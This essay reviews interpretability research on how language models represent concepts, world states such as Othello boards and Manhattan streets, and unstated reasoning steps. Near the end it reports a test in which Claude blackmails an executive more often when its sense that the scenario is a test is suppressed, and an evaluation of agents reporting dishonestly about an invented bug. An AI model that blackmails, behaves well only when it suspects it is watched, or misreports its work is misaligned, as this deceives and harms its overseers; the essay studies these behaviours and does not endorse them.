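Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of neuron poles, not cases. They also found that what a neuron writes keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, so making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for related ideas.

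The "John" neuron is easy to interpret, but it represents a word rather than a concept. Beckmann and Queloz describe conceptual understanding as connecting the different forms in which one thing appears. This neuron instead connects two different things that happen to share a form. So finding neurons that are easy to interpret doesn't by itself show that they represent anything beyond the text.

### Which findings depend on the tool

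If Goodfire is right, much of what researchers believed about how models store concepts was wrong, or at least exaggerated. Concepts would be much more closely tied to particular neurons than they thought, and finding them would not require training a second network. The case that models have concepts would be largely unaffected. Each neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream, so a direction for fear can exist there whether one neuron or five hundred produced it.

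The results least open to doubt are those in which researchers changed an activation and the model's behaviour changed as predicted. The emotion directions were computed from averages, and Dumas and colleagues copied whole activations in their patching experiments, so neither relied on a sparse autoencoder to define the concept. Claims about how many features a model has, or how fine-grained they are, are much more open to doubt.

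Mackey and colleagues trained a tiny network to add modulo 53 and to reproduce a short list of numbers. The network did its addition on two circles, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. In a sparse autoencoder with 28 features, 22 of them each covered a patch of the surface formed by the two circles. Someone who saw only the list of features might have counted 22 separate concepts and missed the circles.

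The newer work also relies on a tool that may mislead. Shone and Dunlap read what neurons contribute with the J-lens, the method that ties directions to particular words. Mackey and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, one can alter a model so that its J-lens readings change while its behaviour on ordinary text doesn't, and they trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the readings in this way. The readings depend partly on how the model would respond to activations that ordinary text never produces. The 1% figure may still be right, but someone should check it by another method. Anthropic's swap of "Spanish" for "French" is stronger evidence because it changed the model's answers.

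In their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared single neurons with trained tools on practical tasks. Neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some of what a model represents about a text is evidently easier to read from many neurons together than from any single neuron, however clean.

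## Do the representations track the world or only the text?

A sceptic can accept that models represent concepts such as fear and largeness, and still say that these representations only summarise how people use words. Frightening things appear in similar sentences, so a system that had learned only which words go together might well have a direction for fear. To test this objection, researchers need text that comes from a situation they know completely, ideally a board game, so that they can compare the situation with what is inside the model.

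### A model trained on lists of Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but a list of moves doesn't record these changes.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer trained on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, with no description of the board, of which squares are adjacent (such as B4 and C4), or of the discs' colours. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29%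 before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained the model again, its error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

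To find out whether the model uses this internal board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose one square, such as E6 with a white disc, and nudged the activations until the probe read the disc as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation, L is the probe's loss measured with the altered board as the correct answer, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit in several layers because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc.

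Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the altered board has N legal moves, the model's N most likely predictions should now be those moves. The researchers counted as errors every illegal move among the N predictions and every legal move missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This last result is the hardest for the sceptic to explain, because the model can't have learned from its training data which moves follow those boards.

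Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The model records discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction stands for black. Linear probes for colour were right about 75% of the time, roughly the accuracy of recognising the empty squares and guessing the colour of each disc. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time.

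Editing the board also became much simpler. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, with 0.10 errors per board, and adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors.

Models already trained on ordinary language can also learn the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found similar board features in all of them.

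### How the model computes the board

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each one. A transformer can't do this over a whole game, because the finished board exists only in its upper layers, and the lower layers at the next move can't access the upper layers at earlier moves. The model therefore has to use its eight layers to work out the board again from the list of moves each time.

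*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, proposes that the model relies on many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. Other rules identify legal moves. The researchers found neurons in three of the layers that detect 75.2% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, almost perfectly in each case.

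*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that short lists of conditions about the board could predict the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. The researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move that the pattern made legal fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.76% of cases. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but the model usually has other ways to reach the same prediction. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports mild evidence against the local rules, after one proposed set of rules for flipping discs turned out to be wrong.

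Nanda and colleagues also noticed that, from about the middle of a game, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions at that stage, so any shortcut works alongside the board, which fits the patchwork view.

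An ordinary Othello program has one rule for flipping discs and applies it everywhere. The trained model seems to use hundreds of special cases instead of a compact set of rules, yet its representation of the current position is almost always right.

A sceptic might reply that Othello is a special case. The board alone determines which moves can come next, so a perfect predictor of the moves has to track the board. In ordinary writing, by contrast, most sentences about Paris don't depend on where it is.

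### Maps and calendars inside language models

Language models represent the locations of places such as Paris. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes that could recover the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical events from models' activations for their names. Other researchers found that the activations for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, and those for years lie along a curve.

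Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived all of these shapes from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Their starting point is a standard measure of association between two words:

association(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i) is how often word i occurs, and P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur close together. If each word appears in 1% of short passages, we would expect both in 0.01% of them by chance. If both appear in 0.04%, their association is log 4, or 1.39.

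Older programs such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector, learned entirely from such pairs. In effect, they find vectors whose dot products match the associations. (A dot product multiplies the numbers in the same position in two vectors and adds the results.) Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products, so the associations alone are enough to place the seasons in order around a circle.

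Karkada and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the association between two months depends only on the time between them, which fits Wikipedia well. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, each month's vector is then proportional to

[a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …]

The first pair of numbers traces the circle, and the later pairs add smaller ripples. When the association fades exponentially with time, the sizes are approximately

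aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where a larger σ means a slower fade. At σ = 1, the second pair is about half the size of the first. The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can still read the date from the curve, because a weighted sum of waves of different lengths can approximate a straight line. The same reasoning applies to maps. A probe needs about twice as many components to halve the researchers' bound on the squared error for dates, and about four times as many for places.

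### Whether word counts explain the map away

This result weakens one argument for world models. If word2vec can produce a map by counting pairs of words, then finding a map in a large language model doesn't show that the model does anything more sophisticated. To show that, researchers have to find out what the model does with the map.

The map may still reflect more than words, though. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics and computed new vectors with 1,000 numbers each, leaving out "May" because it has other meanings. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The circle remained because thousands of other words also depend on the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the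 months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The researchers explain this with a hidden variable t, the time of year, which makes each word more or less likely:

P(word | t) = P(word) × (1 + g(t − t_word))

Each word has its own peak, t_word, where g is largest. The explanation of the circle therefore begins with the seasons, which affect what people write, and through that the word counts and the vectors. The circle comes from co-occurrence and also tracks the world, because the co-occurrences carry information about the calendar. I expect them to carry distortions too. London and New York probably appear together more often than their distance would predict, so a map built from word counts alone should put them too close together.

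There are also signs that pair counts don't fully explain the representations. The proofs cover only programs like word2vec, whereas a language model adjusts its vectors to the context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues also cite work in which language models use circular representations to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November.

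*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) compares the two explanations as models train. Its models learned from data that used one token for a thing in the surroundings and another for the word that names it. Early in training, the thing's token helped a model predict the word roughly in proportion to how often the two had occurred together. Later improvements did not follow those counts, which suggests that the models had learned something more general.

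### An incoherent map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual evidence for world models is too easy to obtain. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

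Their own tests use whole sequences of moves instead of single ones. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, here 1%. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state of the world, so the model should accept exactly the same continuations after both. It fails on a pair if it accepts a continuation after the first sequence but not after the second. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states, where some continuations are legal in only one state. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only in the correct state. Precision is the share of the continuations accepted in only one state that are legal only in that state.

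Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random wandering.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
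|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the random-route model's output. The map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. Random mistakes didn't explain this, since correct routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

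The shortest-route model also handled detours badly. It normally produced valid routes 99% of the time, but this fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its choices with its least likely legal turn, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-route model did far better, and still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75% of its choices.

The Othello model trained on random games passed both tests, but a version trained on championship games did badly. A model may learn more about the rules from random games because they cover many positions that skilled players avoid.

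Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues could follow. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

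### A good map and a poor sense of location

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-route taxi model. Each intersection had its own direction in the activations. When they edited the activations to move the taxi next to its destination, the model's next turn took it there in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To check for streets, they inserted one intersection's direction, gave the model a turn and recorded which intersections' directions grew most. The correct intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

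The model also represented the direction of its destination. When the researchers removed this representation, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The errors occurred mostly because the model misrepresented its current position. It stores 4,516 intersections in superposition, so the directions that represent them overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The model then predicts a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection. The rides used to reconstruct the strange map started a median of 32 moves from their destinations, whereas training rides typically started nine moves away.

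In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the model's activations clearly represented a wrong intersection more strongly than the true one. Removing the wrong intersection's direction reduced the probability of an illegal move by 55%, and strengthening the true one's reduced it by 56%. Unlike the steering experiments with languages and emotions, these interventions largely corrected an error the model had made on its own.

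Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model failed on 94 of them, but its activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test evidently measures both whether the model recognises that two routes end in the same place and how hard the rest of the ride is.

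The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the model's output therefore differed from the map inside the model. Their tests still detected a weakness, since 8.5% of the rides used to draw the map included an illegal move. This model is unreliable, as Marcus says models are, but not for the reason he gives, which is that they lack a picture of the situation. The detailed analysis covers only the random-route model, which did best on the original tests. The models trained on shortest routes may well have much worse maps.

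### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also represent the state of a situation without representing the laws that govern it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Despite the name, it doesn't read activations. They train a model further on a small set of new examples whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then study how it fills in the rest. They repeat this with many sets of examples. For yes-or-no answers, there are two scores:

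R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A model that relies on the state should give the same answer whenever the state is the same, and often different answers when the states differ.

Their main example is a transformer with 109 million weights, which they trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

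F = G m₁m₂ / r²

with m₁ and m₂ the two masses and r the distance between them. The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsense such as a cosine of a cosine of one mass, and a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

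A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for R-IB, no better than an untrained one. When researchers trained Othello models to output the board, the boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. Training on moves seems to favour features that distinguish one set of legal moves from another. The taxi model shows the same tendency, since it uses similar directions to represent intersections with the same legal turns. These results are compatible with the probes and edits, which show that an Othello model represents the board and uses it to choose moves. The model may not rely on that representation when it learns a new task.

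*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit model's failure with gravity partly to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins began with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly (R² of 0.86). Gravity depends on distance, so the model had little chance of finding the law without an accurate measure of it.

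Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers plain coordinates, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What the models learned depended on how many past positions in the orbit they were given. With 100 positions, linear probes could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force more accurately than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

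The first kind of model resembles Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton, who explained them by a force. The Kepler-like model predicted better over long stretches. Training a model only to predict therefore does not favor the deeper law if a description of the curve works as well or better. The simulations were also simpler than the original ones, because the sun's pull at a given distance was always the same and the force depended only on position. Liu and colleagues read the force with probes but did not test whether the model used it.

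### Accuracy and reference

People who argue about whether a model "really" represents Manhattan may be asking whether the structure inside the model matches the streets, or whether anything in the model refers to Manhattan. Researchers can measure how well the structure matches, and the answer varies from model to model and from one part of the world to another.

Being connected to the world and having an accurate map can each occur without the other. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can talk about Manhattan and be wrong about nearly every street. A model trained on Tolkien's novels might recover an excellent map of Middle-earth, which doesn't exist. Karkada and colleagues describe a model's internal colour wheel as "a form of perceptual grounding", but the wheel shows only that the model has the relations between colours right, which the octopus could have done too.

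Philosophers disagree about what reference would require. According to one theory, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, an internal state represents something if a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because past hearts were selected for pumping it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training is a selection process of this kind. On their view, when the taxi model activates its representation of the wrong intersection, it misrepresents where the taxi is.

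A follower of Bender and Koller can answer that training selected those activations because they helped predict the next direction in a list, and that the streets affected training only through the lists. Theories of reference differ on whether that indirect connection is enough for the activations to refer to the streets.

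## Do models work out steps and plan words before writing them?

An internal map of Manhattan represents a situation that the text has already described. To reason, a model must also produce a result that isn't in the text and then use it to reach the next one. Models can write these steps down, but they may also carry out some of them in the activations behind a single token, without writing them out. Training can encourage this, because corrections from later tokens can shape earlier computations, but that doesn't show that models do it.

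According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic researchers traced in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons through several steps without writing them out and plans rhymes in advance. Their method needed a large set of learned features and produced a separate diagram for each prompt. Their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the J-lens, a tool that needs fewer resources, and used it to test the same two abilities on more prompts and in newer models.

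### How the J-lens works

A model's final matrix, W_U, turns the activation at the top layer into a score for every token. The logit lens, an older tool, applies W_U directly to an activation from a lower layer. This works well near the top but often produces gibberish further down, where layers store information in a different format. The J-lens translates the activation into the final layer's format before applying W_U.

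To find the translation, imagine adding a tiny vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes up through the remaining layers, and attention also carries it to later positions. At the final layer, the activation at position t′, which is either t or a later position, changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of rates of change. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final activation changes per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier activation.

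A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention something with whatever it is doing in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, the Anthropic researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts resembling training text, over starting positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Suppose a nudge in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 in three prompts, while a nudge in another direction changes it by 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The averages are 0.4 and 0. The first direction makes the model more likely to output "spider" in almost any context. The second can have a larger effect, but that effect depends entirely on the context, so it cancels out in the average.

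The reading for an activation h is then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its final matrix. The result is a ranked list of tokens that h disposes the model to write, now or later. Each row of the combined matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, called its J-lens vector.

*J-Space* compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using a prompt that begins "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and tops the list from layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, the list changes to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

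Barez and colleagues note that the readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly give the next token.

Typically only about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once beyond what random directions would show. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive strengths. Every activation has a part in the J-space and a remainder outside it, so the J-space isn't a separate compartment. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

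### Swapping one concept for another

If "spider" appears in a reading, it might still play no part in the answer. To find out, the researchers exchange it for another concept. They put the J-lens vectors for the two words side by side in a matrix V and work out how strongly the activation contains each:

c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the two strengths that come closest to reproducing h, even when the vectors aren't at right angles. Then they exchange the strengths, an operation written σ, and put the result back:

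h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

If "spider" were the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" were (0, 1, 0), the activation (4, 1, 7) would contain "spider" at strength 4 and "ant" at strength 1. Swapping the two strengths would give (1, 4, 7) and leave whatever the 7 represents unchanged.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answered "6".

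They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each substitute at random from the same category as the original. A swap counted as a success if the right answer for the substitute became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider" for "ant") took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), by a median of about 17%, so the model was using the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer. If the first swap had worked only because the vector for "spider" contained a little of the vector for "8", it would have been changing the answer directly, and both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

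The researchers also tested whether the J-space part of a concept affects the model's answer more than the rest. Without using the lens, they built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. Only about 10–15% of this vector's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder and also held the J-space part at its original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%.

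One J-space representation can serve several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the reading. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there in directions that don't match the words.

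### Several steps in a row

Larger calculations do appear in the readings. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. In the J-lens list, 21 reaches the top about 71% of the way up the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers, which is the order the calculation requires. Activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens, showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

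Claude can also do arithmetic while writing about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to calculate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine", then to "seven", and finally, at the last layers, to the rest of "crookedly".

In another test, the model had been choosing between A and B, had last chosen A, and learned that the result had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the readings contained words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the two sets of directions reversed the choice in both versions. The readings are hard to explain as predictions of the next word, because neither "repeat" nor "switch" was a permitted reply.

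A model's unstated judgments can also affect more serious decisions. In the test that tempts Claude to blackmail an executive, the readings for Sonnet 4.5 include "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 when the researchers removed the directions for such words. It still declined in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so its suspicion that the scenario was a test explains only part of its good behaviour. The result is also less clear-cut than the spider swap because the model writes out its reasoning in these runs, and the intervention may have worked partly by stopping it from writing words such as "test".

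### Planning a rhyme

A model can rhyme without planning. At the end of the second line, it can look back at the last word of the first and choose a rhyme then, just as a model in the two-string language need not look back at "a" until "c". Planning in a stronger sense means that the model chooses a rhyme earlier and that this choice affects the words leading up to it.

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing that "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning", a word that comes before the rhyme and doesn't need to rhyme itself, suggests that the model had chosen the rhyme before reaching it.

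That example is a single couplet, and experiments on open models suggest that many models don't plan this way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used activation patching on pairs of prompts whose first lines call for different rhymes. If a model has already chosen a rhyme by the end of the first line, patching the activation at the line break should transfer that choice. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the most effective layer produced the other prompt's rhyme 63% of the time. The rate was much lower in every other model tested, regardless of size. Patching the last word of the first line, however, worked in every model family at sizes of about 3 billion weights and up. Most of these models apparently keep the rhyme information at that word and retrieve it when they generate the rhyme.

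*What's the plan?* (2026) found that two attention heads in Gemma2 9B fetch information about the rhyme from the last word of the first line and the line break after it. The researchers steered the model towards a different rhyme, then copied only the output of those two heads from the steered run into an ordinary one. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect. Later MLP layers turned the information into particular words. Preparing the answer to a question seemed to use a different circuit, so a model that plans rhymes may have no general ability to plan.

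### What a model can do without the J-space

A great deal of what models write depends much less on the J-space. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about a Spanish passage, but Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected the change of language when a French sentence interrupted the passage, even though its J-space now represented the surrounding text as French.

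Line length enters the J-space only for some tasks, which makes the contrast even clearer. While Claude was continuing a passage with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When they asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap. The pattern held across eleven passages. The model evidently has the count in every case, but moves it into the J-space when it has to name the number or do something new with it.

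To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next words, so that they wouldn't simply be deleting the answer. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and used Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for comparison.

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change | Multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage; judging sentiment; judging grammar |
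| Well below an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions; analogies; decoding a simple cipher; trivia questions; translation; summaries; sonnets |
| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | School mathematics, tested with and without written working |

With the heaviest ablation, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

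At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed the next-token prediction much less than it did on two-step questions. Where it did make a difference, the original prediction tended to rely on something the text only implied, such as the nationality of the botanist who named a species. In those cases, the ablated model produced a plausible but more generic continuation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the ablated model as fluent but lacking its "higher-order cognitive functions".

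The critics are therefore partly right, since a model can write a good deal of text without the kind of silent reasoning described here. But the difference between reasoning and recall doesn't fully explain which tasks suffer from the ablation. Multiple-choice exam questions and trivia questions both draw on stored facts, yet only the trivia scores fell, perhaps because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest, as a working definition, calling a task "automatic" if it doesn't need the J-space, which makes it true by definition that automatic tasks survive the ablation.

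The J-space is already present and in use in the base model, so predicting text is enough to produce it.

The researchers also predicted that if a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak, training it to say something when interrupted should affect how it thinks when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They tested it, without interruptions, on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

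### A partial replication

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two junior colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model weaker than Claude. Nanda's account is one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited and published together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

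Several results held up at least partly. Swapping J-lens vectors weakly shifted what Qwen reported. Telling it to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well, and the team successfully read and swapped concepts in a multilingual test. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks mistakes by the team or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures, but the cause is not yet known.

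On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. For example, the vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus one for "capital city". Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could then work out in parallel that the question concerns something French and that the answer is a capital, and add the two vectors. It would not have to identify France first and then look up its capital. Swapping "France" for "China" would still change the answer, because it would change one of the vectors in the sum.

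The difference in depth counts against this explanation for Claude. If "France" and "Paris" both had their effect through a general concept of Frenchness, swapping either one should have a similar effect in the same layers. In Claude's middle layers, however, swapping the intermediate concept had the greater effect. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and he regards the J-space as a useful but rough approximation of it. The evidence for silent two-step recall is fairly strong for Claude, but the question is still open for Qwen.

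Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that Qwen does at least represent an unstated step. They gave it a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot. The prompt doesn't contain "Italy", but they could recover the word from Qwen's activations after using a lens to translate them across 39 layers. Activations translated that far matched the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. A lens can evidently pick out a concept the model is working with even when it rarely predicts the output.

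### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads, appears in the J-lens's list as the separate entries "prompt" and "injection". The list also doesn't show how its entries are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. The Anthropic researchers couldn't make sense of the list at some positions.

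The lens's readings depend heavily on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's team found these tokens in the lens's readings for crossword clues, gibberish and other text that was hard to interpret. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun. When the team steered it away from those tokens, it listed the health benefits of eggs instead. The team chose these examples by hand and calls the finding preliminary. An English-language model might well have a similar representation that the lens can't show, because no single English token stands for it.

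Even for concepts that do have a token, the averaging favours some kinds of direction over others. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, an October paper, worked out which. For a direction v of length 1, they split the size of the J-lens's response into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the change at the final layer when the activation moves along v. The second, ρ_τ, measures how steady that change is from one later token to the next, and the third, ρ_c, measures how similar it is from one text to another. Both lie between 0 and 1. A direction with values of 2, 0.9 and 0.8 scores their product, 1.44. A direction with values of 5, 0.2 and 0.5 scores only 0.5, although its average change is two and a half times as large.

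The lens should therefore pick up the topic of a document, which stays the same for many tokens, more readily than the grammatical type of each word. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they could set how long each hidden variable persisted and how fast it changed. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. J-lens directions also scored higher than random ones on all three factors in four open language models.

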